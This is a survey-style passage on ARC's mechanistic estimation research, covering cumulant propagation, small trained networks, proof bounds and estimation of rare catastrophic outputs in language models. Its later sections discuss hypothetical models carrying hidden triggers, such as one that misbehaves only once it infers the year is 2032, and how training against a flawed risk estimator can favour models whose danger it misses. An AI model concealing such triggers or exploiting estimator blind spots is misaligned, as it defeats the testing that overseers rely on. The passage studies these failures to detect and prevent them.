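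The survey also covers an entry that improved on cumulant propagation at this depth. The entry kept the cumulants up to third order and estimated the fourth-order ones from a few patterns in how the covariances respond to changes. On 30 test networks, its squared error was 77 percent lower than that of ordinary cumulant propagation with K = 3, and 48 percent lower than with K = 4, which takes about 200 times as much compute. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread sample. The same team got a better score by sampling the network, using a mechanistic estimate for the ninth layer to judge how far off the sample was there, and correcting the final average accordingly. The correction reduced the squared error by 18 percent.

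In phase 2 the order reversed. A contestant who published a detailed account in September 2026, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, found that cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the new networks. The factorised algorithm with K = 3 would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7, so much of the work went into making it cheaper. These are some of the results along the way:

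| Method | Mean squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Adding third cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| Adding approximate fourth cumulants | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| After further savings | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

Tracking third cumulants reduced the error almost 90-fold. Most of the earlier layers' contributions to these cumulants still matter at the end of the network. Leaving out even one layer's contribution made the error about four times larger, and setting the third cumulant of each neuron's input to zero in the last layer alone made it ten times larger. Zero is therefore a poor default for the third cumulants in these networks, even though the networks have no learned structure.

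Computing the fourth cumulants properly would have used almost the entire budget. But 504aldo found that an important group of them was roughly proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. Using this rule instead of setting those cumulants to zero halved the error without extra computation. Nobody has established why the proportionality holds. 504aldo fitted the constants to eight sample networks, so this part of the method relies on measurement as well as deduction.

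The entry was in tenth place when 504aldo wrote the account. The leaders had slightly lower errors and used about 15 percent of the budget. Their methods were not public, and 504aldo could not explain their results with any known form of cumulant propagation.

### Products of random functions

ARC has also looked for estimators that match sampling on problems other than neural networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers averages of the form

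E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × ... × F(cₖ, x)],

where F is a simple function, c₁ to cₖ are random, and the average is over x. If F is 1 when x meets some condition and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that x meets all k conditions.

In one of these problems, each condition is that x lies on a particular side of a random plane through the origin. The points on one side of a plane form a half-space, and each half-space contains x with probability 1/2, so the default estimate of the probability that x lies in all k half-spaces is 1/2ᵏ. Suppose there are two half-spaces, and let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to their boundary planes and point into them. If the inner product of v₁ and v₂ is 0.1, the half-spaces overlap more than the default assumes, and the true probability is 0.26594 rather than the default estimate of 0.25.

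For this pair, ARC's method would replace the first condition, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the plane, with its best linear approximation, 1/2 + (v₁ · x)/√(2π). It would then multiply this by the second condition and average over x, which gives 1/4 + 0.1/(2π) = 0.26592. Keeping only the linear part of one condition removes nearly all of the error.

With more half-spaces, the method brings in one condition at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial, because the exact product would soon become too complicated to store. ARC calls such methods deduction–projection estimators. They deduce the next step of a computation and then project the result onto a simpler description. Cumulant propagation also does this, using a list of cumulants as the simpler description.

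The choice of what to keep depends on the conditions still to come, because the goal is an accurate average at the end, not an accurate description of the product itself. The estimator can use the known distribution of the remaining conditions to identify which features of the product are likely to affect that average, and discard the others.

ARC used this approach for two more problems. In one, the conditions are random clauses of three variables each, and the average is the share of assignments that make the whole formula true. The default estimate is (7/8)ᵏ for k clauses. In the other, the average gives the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. Up to logarithmic factors, ARC's estimators match or beat sampling for half-spaces and formulas, but they trail it by more than that for permanents.

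Permanents are easy to estimate if the entries are random choices of +1 and −1, because the products in the permanent are uncorrelated and each has an expected value of 0. A 10 × 10 table has 3,628,800 such products, so their average is typically about 0.0005 from zero, and guessing 0 is as accurate as sampling 3.6 million of them. When the entries are zeros and ones, no product is negative, so the products can't cancel.

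ARC hoped that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so adding up the errors for every N gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports on the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic gain in speed. The paper gives estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, remains open.

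## Small trained networks

Training makes neurons depend on one another in ways that neurons in a random network do not. A training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights slightly to reduce a single measure of error, the loss. The best value for one weight depends on all the others, so the weights of different neurons are fitted to one another. For example, one neuron may respond to a useful signal mixed with interference and another to the interference alone, so that a later neuron can subtract the second output from the first to recover the signal.

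Suppose neurons A and B each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and a later neuron computes A − B. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). Under the presumption of independence, the covariance is 0 and the predicted variance is 2. The true variance is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller. Tracking the covariance fixes this only if the algorithm's estimate is almost exactly right. If it estimates 0.98 instead of 0.99, an error of 1 percent, it predicts a variance of 0.04, twice the true value.

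In a random network of width 256, two first-layer neurons typically have a correlation of about ±0.06, so near-cancellations hardly ever occur. ARC's algorithm for random networks tracks the lowest-order departures from bell curves. In a trained network, ARC expects particular higher-order departures to matter much more.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

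These are recurrent neural networks (RNNs). They read one number at a time and keep a running state of d neurons, which starts at zero. At each step,

new state = ReLU(A × old state + b × next number),

where A is a d × d matrix and b is a list of d weights. After the last number, another matrix turns the state into one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. For a sequence of n numbers, this takes d² + d + nd parameters.

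| Sequence length | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version ARC built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

The task is to estimate a network's accuracy on independent standard normal inputs by analysing its weights. If we presume that the network's answer is independent of the right answer, the estimates are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/10. ARC accepts an estimate like 1/10 as mechanistic but very crude. The accuracy above these estimates comes from the dependence that training created between the network's answer and the right one.

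### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, x and then y, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network finds it using two neurons. After the first step, the neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). At most one of these is positive, and subtracting the second from the first gives x. After the next step, the neurons hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The final scores are y − x for the first position and x − y for the second, so the smaller number gets the higher score.

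Treating the first pair of neurons as independent would give their difference a variance of 0.68 instead of 1. More importantly, it would leave out the fact that their difference equals x, which the network needs to compare x with y.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less exact weights. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores is linear in each of six wedges of the input plane. The network always answers correctly in four of the wedges. In the other two, the weights on x and y should be equal but match only to about one part in 2,048. This tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the line x = y, and the network gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. About 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, fall there, which is very close to the measured error rate.

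This calculation takes a handful of operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

### Surprise accounting

ARC scores its estimates in two ways. One compares their squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC adds enough random noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, and averages the squared error over many noisy copies.

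The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The total is the surprise of the facts the explanation relies on plus the surprise of the network's behavior given those facts.

ARC demonstrated this on the eight-input circuit that always outputs 1 because its two halves compute opposite values. There are 256 possible inputs:

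| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates uses 15 bits and saves only just over 15, but the last improvement depends on it.

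For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Checking which weight is larger in four of the wedges takes 4 more. Checking the near-equality in each of the other two wedges takes 11 bits, because a match to one part in 2,048 has a probability of about 2⁻¹¹. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. Forty bits plausibly meets that standard, since making those weights nearly equal probably took optimization. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured how many bits of optimization training used. At 32 bits per parameter, the size of the weights gives an upper limit of 320 bits for this network and 13,824 for the one with 432 parameters.

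### Why the largest of the three is out of reach

Checking every region of the input space separately works for the ten-parameter network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, which are parts of the network that behave almost alike. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

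For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for recognizable quantities in the neurons instead. Two of the neurons, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. If they hold u and v, the next number z changes them to approximately

u → u + v and v → ReLU(z − u − v).

Starting from zero, the sequence 3, 1, 5 takes the pair (u, v) through (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The sum u + v is the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive, and v is the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. These neurons do not vary independently, because the higher the maximum is, the less likely the next number is to raise it.

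Three more neurons combine these values to find the maximum when one recent number is left out. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC's hand-built version computes all ten such maxima.

That accounts for 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built version. Its descriptions are also approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. Knowing what some neurons do has therefore not produced a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to improve on here, since 10,000 random sequences are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

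ARC posed matching this as an open challenge, and said success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be a huge milestone. A reader replied with a summary of private software. It had apparently computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly by adding up the network's errors on sequences where two numbers of neighbouring rank are nearly equal.

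The summary gives 0.953019 for both this calculation and sampling. An average over a million random sequences would typically be off by about 0.0002, so agreement to six decimal places suggests that both figures came from the same sequences. In that case, the software sorted observed errors into categories and did not predict how many there would be. No public result has met the challenge, which requires a prediction.

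### The same weights at every step

Each layer of a random MLP has a new weight matrix, which mixes any pattern from the earlier layers with fresh random signs. An RNN multiplies its state by the same matrix A at every step, so the state already depends on A when A acts on it again.

In a simplified example, each of ten steps multiplies a number by either 2 or 1/2, with equal probability. If the steps are independent, the doublings and halvings mostly cancel, and the number typically grows or shrinks by a factor of about 9. If all ten steps use the same multiplier, the number always grows or shrinks by a factor of 1,024. An estimator that presumed independence would give a change that large a probability of only 0.2 percent.

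Training can exploit the reuse of weights. The hand-built network for two numbers subtracts x from y exactly because it uses the same weights to read x and, one step later, y.

Weight reuse makes even untrained RNNs difficult. ARC expects random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs, because RNNs can in principle perform any computation and are far more likely to contain interesting structure by chance. It thinks an estimator for random RNNs might be major progress towards one for all networks.

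### A trained second layer

ARC has also studied a simpler kind of trained network that has a very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights. Training changes only the second layer of weights, which combines the hidden neurons into a single number f. The output is an activation function applied to f.

Cumulant propagation worked for random networks because higher cumulants mattered less and less. A trained second layer can reverse this. Suppose training makes f equal to 10 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The first four cumulants of f are then about 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so an algorithm that keeps only the first few drops the largest ones. If the output is ReLU(f − 5), its true average is 0.005, but replacing f with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance gives an estimate of practically zero.

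ARC instead writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The coefficients of degree 1 form a list, those of degree 2 a square table, those of degree 3 a cube, and so on. Every cumulant of f is an infinite sum, and each term is computed by multiplying some of these tables together and adding up the results.

This leaves two problems. The first is finding the tables, which ARC supplies as advice. With ten inputs, the tables up to degree 5 contain 111,110 numbers in total, fewer than the number of second-layer weights if there are a million hidden neurons. ARC believes that an algorithm could learn the tables while the network trains. The second problem is adding up the infinite sum. Brute force works if the hidden layer is far larger than the input. For less extreme cases, ARC was looking for ways to recognize early that a term is too small to matter. In 2025, ARC reported substantial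 progress but no complete solution.

### Building advice while training runs

These tables are one instance of a broader plan, which ARC compares to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step, so that the advice always accounts for the structure learned so far. The "train and explain" variant of the matching sampling principle requires such an algorithm, and ARC accepts that it could double the compute needed to produce a network.

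A record of training can explain behavior whose cause would be hard to find in the finished weights. Suppose a training algorithm generates a thousand random circuits, each with 1,024 possible inputs, and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. A typical random circuit outputs 1 on half its inputs, but the best of a thousand does so on about 55 percent. The chosen circuit's structure may not account for the extra five percentage points, but an estimator that is given the selection method can predict them without running the circuit.

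The estimator has to accept that information unchecked, since checking it could mean repeating the search. ARC considers this acceptable when the advice comes from an algorithm that monitored the training. It would be a problem if the advice came from someone with a reason to mislead.

Analysing a network may even require watching it train. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but according to ARC, an algorithm that recorded each piece of structure as it formed could avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that mechanistic estimation can match any other estimation procedure, not only sampling, given the training history or a description of how the parameters were selected.

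The form of this advice is undecided. One idea is to describe a more structured random process from which the trained weights would be a typical draw, so that the trained network can be treated as a kind of random network. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. For example, if a network first scrambles its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the useful pattern may be in the scrambled values rather than in the weights.

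### Proofs and accumulated errors

A proof that doesn't assume errors are independent must cover the case where they all point the same way. If a calculation contains n errors of size up to e, their total can reach n·e. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and their total is typically about √n·e. For 10,000 errors of 0.001 each, the worst case is 10 and the typical total is 0.1.

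The typical total of 0.1 depends heavily on the presumption of independence. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the total rises to about 1. An estimator for a trained network therefore has to look for weak correlations that many errors share, as well as strong ones between particular neurons.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured what proofs can achieve on small networks. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

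The team then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy, using its understanding of the networks to shorten the proofs:

| Proof | Operations needed | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat parts of the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without accounting for a shared variable | 2 million | 34.9% |

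The last two rows show how a proof can lose accuracy by ignoring that two terms depend on the same variable. Suppose y is between 0 and 1 and we want the smallest possible value of y + (−y). The sum is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, as if y could be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving most of the shared variable's effect into one term before bounding each term.

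They had no such remedy for errors without a recognizable pattern. One component of the network, a product of several matrices, determines how much attention each number receives. This product is very close to a simpler matrix with a single pattern, because its strongest pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. But when they simplified the matrices in the product separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates.

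ARC tried this on the same network. Its explanation roughly follows the proof that gave 95.3 percent, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but it comes with no guarantee.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a later attempt to produce the proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in all of a model's layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and add more. If every layer could double the incoming error and add 0.01, the bound after ten layers would be about 10, even if the actual errors mostly cancelled.

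Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once. The team trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap, using a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 percent of the total feature strength at a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 92 percent with a 25 percent increase in relative reconstruction error. Reducing the overlap makes a layer easier to bound, and the team obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers. For the whole model, the errors were still too large to guarantee anything.

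### ARC's direction since Christiano's return

Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as its executive director in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has also appointed him to its board. At ARC, his priority for the first six months is finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and correct misaligned behavior.

The plan is to use the advice built during training to estimate how often a network would behave unacceptably, and then train the network to reduce that estimate. Christiano wants the explanations to capture everything a network has learned. He is prepared to abandon any method if its computation grows faster than training's as networks get larger.

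In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets behind this plan. He thinks it very likely that all computational behavior has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

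Small trained networks are an early test. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC acknowledged that it did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of turning learned structure into advice. It said that good examples on simple models would be "a huge win", and continued failure "a huge red flag".

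## Very rare outputs of a model

ARC's 432-parameter network gives a wrong answer about once in 21 inputs, so a few thousand random runs are enough to measure its error rate well. But a disastrous output from an AI system may appear once in a billion runs, or less often, and a test of a few thousand runs will almost certainly miss it. Assuming independence and multiplying probabilities gives an estimate immediately, but a single overlooked correlation can make it wrong by many orders of magnitude.

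These tiny probabilities matter because popular models answer billions of requests, and because a change in the inputs can make a failure much more common than it was in testing.

### Three conditions and a shared trigger

ARC's example of a detector with three conditions comes from a proposed training scheme. The detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. One process searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophic outputs as likely as possible, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. Both processes need an estimate of this probability.

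If the three one-in-a-million conditions for a flag are independent, they all hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. ARC says that estimating the three probabilities separately would take roughly three million samples, compared with 10¹⁸ for sampling flags directly. Three million is close to the minimum, since a million runs produce only one case of a given condition on average, and none 37 percent of the time. With a hundred million runs, we could measure each probability to within about 10 percent and the product to within about 17 percent. Waiting for a flag would still take about ten billion times as many runs.

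Now suppose that some trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the input, appears with probability 10⁻⁷ and makes all three conditions true. When the trigger is absent, each condition holds independently with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. Each condition still has a total probability of one in a million, but all three now hold together with probability

10⁻⁷ + (9 × 10⁻⁷)³ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

This is a hundred billion times the estimate.

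The useful evidence is how often the conditions occur together. Measuring their separate probabilities more precisely would not help, because those are already right. For each condition, the trigger causes a tenth of the cases in which it holds. If somebody collected 100 outputs that met the first condition and checked them for the other two, about ten would meet all three, whereas they should expect none if the conditions were independent.

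That check works well only because this trigger is fairly common. Rarer triggers are harder to notice and can still ruin the estimate:

| Probability of the trigger | True probability of a flag, compared with the estimate | Share of a condition's cases that the trigger causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 100 billion times higher | 1 in 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion times higher | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 million times higher | 1 in 1 million |
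| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 times higher | 1 in 1 billion |

To trust an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, a reasoner has to rule out triggers almost that rare. No feasible number of runs can do this, so the evidence has to come from the model's structure or its history. The reasoner could trace the computation back to look for something that feeds into all three conditions, as the shared inputs did in the logic circuit. They could artificially activate whatever seems to cause one condition and see whether the others also occur. They could also check whether the training data contained anything linking the three. Once they know about the trigger, they can treat the cases with and without it separately, which gives the right answer.

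Assuming independence can cause even larger errors when more probabilities are multiplied. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of the model causes each extreme, and each feature is active one time in a hundred, then assuming independence gives an estimate of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. If the features instead formed ten independent pairs, with the two features in each pair always active together, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰.

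Sometimes the shared cause is in the world rather than in the model. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomise details such as the president's name and hope that some combination triggers the bad behavior. Suppose that three neurons each check one detail, and that the model behaves badly if all three fire. An algorithm could find this mechanism in the weights without identifying what makes each neuron fire.

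If each neuron fires on one randomised newspaper in a thousand, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. That may well be right for the test, because the testers varied the details independently. But in 2032 every real newspaper would have all the details right, so the probability would be close to 1. The estimate is useless as a forecast for 2032, though still valuable as a warning, since it reveals a dangerous branch that training could remove.

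### Rare tokens in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the problem experimentally. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In the experiment, the output is always the highest-scoring token. The task is to estimate how often a particular token, such as "tree", will be the output on random inputs.

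Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of computer code, and English and Spanish words. They drew each token independently of the others, so the inputs were not realistic text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and most of these tokens would not appear in that many ordinary samples.

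Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output requires two particular input tokens, each with probability 1/1,000, so its true probability is one in a million. If we raise both probabilities to 1/2, the output appears a quarter of the time. We weight each appearance by (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average is 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability.

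Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much the token seems to make the target output more likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts from a random input and repeatedly changes tokens, favoring changes that raise the target's score. Neither method presumes that parts of the model are independent, but both estimate a probability of zero if they find no inputs that produce the target.

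For some models, nobody can find inputs that produce a very rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. The presumption of independence still gives a good estimate of the output's probability in this case.

### Recombining activations

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the target scores highest. According to Hilton, bell curves described typical activations better than the extreme ones that matter here.

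Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) relies directly on the presumption of independence. It works on the model's last hidden layer, which represents each input as a list of 512 numbers:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Change the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. This is called whitening.
3. Find the direction in which the smallest step makes the target win. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
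4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of these n² combinations in which the target wins.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs used to find the true probabilities. The program doesn't have to test each one, because the scores are linear in the activations. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win therefore form a single interval. After sorting the values of a, the program can quickly count how many lie in each interval.

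Combining every a with every b treats the two as independent, but whitening guarantees only that their covariance is zero. For example, suppose b is a single number. On one input in a hundred, a and b are each 10 or −10, with their signs chosen by separate coin flips. On all other inputs, both are 0. Each has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, but whenever one is extreme, the other is too.

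| The target wins when | True probability | QLD's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10 and b = 0 | 0 | about 1 in 200 |
| a = 10 and b = −10 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |

Ignoring the same relation makes one estimate far too high and the other a hundred times too low. Recording more activations would not correct either estimate. Wu and Hilton attribute a plateau in QLD's performance to the independence assumption.

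### Which method does best

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, and that the bell curve and plain sampling did worst. This ranking depends on how they scored the estimates. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

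Importance sampling often returns zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved its results, and added a method of their own, GA-AMLS.

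These are the average losses when errors in either direction cost about the same. An estimate that is off by a factor of 10 costs about 3, and one that is off by a factor of 1,000 costs about 59:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance sampling methods by a wide margin, though the size of the margin depends on how heavily the loss is set to penalize an estimate of zero. QLD's errors are still large. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. This bias became an advantage when Parulekar and Liu used a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily, and QLD then beat GA-AMLS on all three models.

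To estimate the probability of a very rare output, GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations and keeps roughly the 40 percent that come closest to producing the target output. It copies these to restore the number to 2,000, changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold, and repeats until the model produces the target output. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. Multiplying the shares doesn't require assuming independence, because each share is conditional on surviving the earlier rounds. An event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

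The random moves also rely on the presumption of independence. To keep the activations realistic, the method needs a model of how they are distributed, and this model treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu examined the effect on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the hardest distribution. When each coordinate followed a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With their standard choice, which makes extreme values more common, one estimate was that low. When they also made the coordinates tend to be extreme together, no estimate was. This last improvement is weak evidence because it concerns a single token, but we would expect it if the coordinates share a cause.

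GA-AMLS is also slow, taking almost seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with a little over a second for QLD. Its lead in the table is less certain than it looks, because the true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² runs. After Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model.

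*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a recent paper by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Its method doesn't presume that parts of the model are independent. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. This needs far fewer samples than testing the original model, but it still requires examples of the harmful behavior.

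### Rare events in random networks

The best results for a method that needs no such examples come from networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation on networks of width 256 to estimate the probability that an output neuron's input would exceed 3. This probability was very small for many of the networks.

The probability of a very rare output is harder to estimate than a model's average output, because small errors in the estimated distribution cause large relative errors in the probability of extreme values. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, it exceeds 3 with a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation is 5 percent larger, that probability more than triples.

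The algorithm tracked cumulants up to the third order and used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Ordinary sampling with N samples does worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1/N. With N = 5,695 and a true probability of about one in 570,000, a hundredth of 1/N, sampling has a typical error of ten times the true value, while the algorithm's error was under 30 percent. The algorithm continued to beat sampling and three other baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 57 million.

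In these networks, an output is extreme because many small contributions happen to add up. Training has not given them a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, that sets off several events at once. The results therefore show that a deductive method can estimate probabilities in a smooth tail that are far too small to estimate by sampling, but they don't test whether it would detect a trigger.

### The same calculation in two layers

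A trained network can contain a shared cause that no method can detect by describing one layer at a time. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, h is a complicated function that returns 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer outputs its input x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do.

If h is too complicated to analyse, the estimator treats h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x. It treats the second layer's result as another independent coin flip, so it estimates that the two match half the time, although they always match. If h returned 60 bits instead of one, the estimated probability of a match would be about 10⁻¹⁸.

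To repair the estimate, someone has to notice that both layers perform the same calculation. The estimator can then treat h(x) as one unknown value that the network uses twice, even if nobody understands h itself. This requires considering all the layers together.

One way to get such links right would be to consider only combinations of activations that some real input produces, but this creates a problem for rare events. Suppose a function has N possible inputs and is equally likely to return 0 on all of them or to return 1 on exactly one, and no feasible calculation can determine which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N). But an estimator limited to real inputs can give a positive estimate only if it includes the one input that returns 1. Since it generally can't determine whether that input exists, its estimate has to be 0.

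An estimator that allows impossible combinations of activations can again give 1/(2N). But a network may check its own results for consistency, and the estimator would give such a check some chance of failing when in reality it always passes. The center concludes that an estimate should probably come from summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, that need not belong to any actual distribution.

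### Training against the estimate

The purpose of estimating these probabilities is to reduce them. If training relies on samples and a dangerous output never appears in one, the model gets no training signal to make that output less likely. An estimate of the output's probability can provide that signal without a single example. But training to lower the estimate will also favor models whose risk it underestimates.

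Two models with the same risk can get very different estimates. In model A, each of the detector's three conditions holds independently with probability 1/100. In model B, all three hold together one time in a million and never hold separately. Both models produce a catastrophic output one time in a million, but an estimator that multiplies the separate probabilities gives 10⁻⁶ for A and 10⁻¹⁸ for B. Training against this estimate would therefore strongly favor B. For any given risk, the estimate is lowest when the conditions occur only together.

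Training also has little reason to remove a trigger that the estimator has missed. In the earlier example, the estimate starts at 10⁻¹⁸ and the true probability is about 10⁻⁷:

| Change to the model | New estimate | New true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Remove every case without the trigger | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁷ |

Removing the trigger eliminates nearly all of the danger but lowers the estimate by only 27 percent, while removing the other cases lowers the estimate a thousandfold without changing the danger. Whether gradient descent would move in this direction depends on which changes are easy to make and on what else the training rewards.

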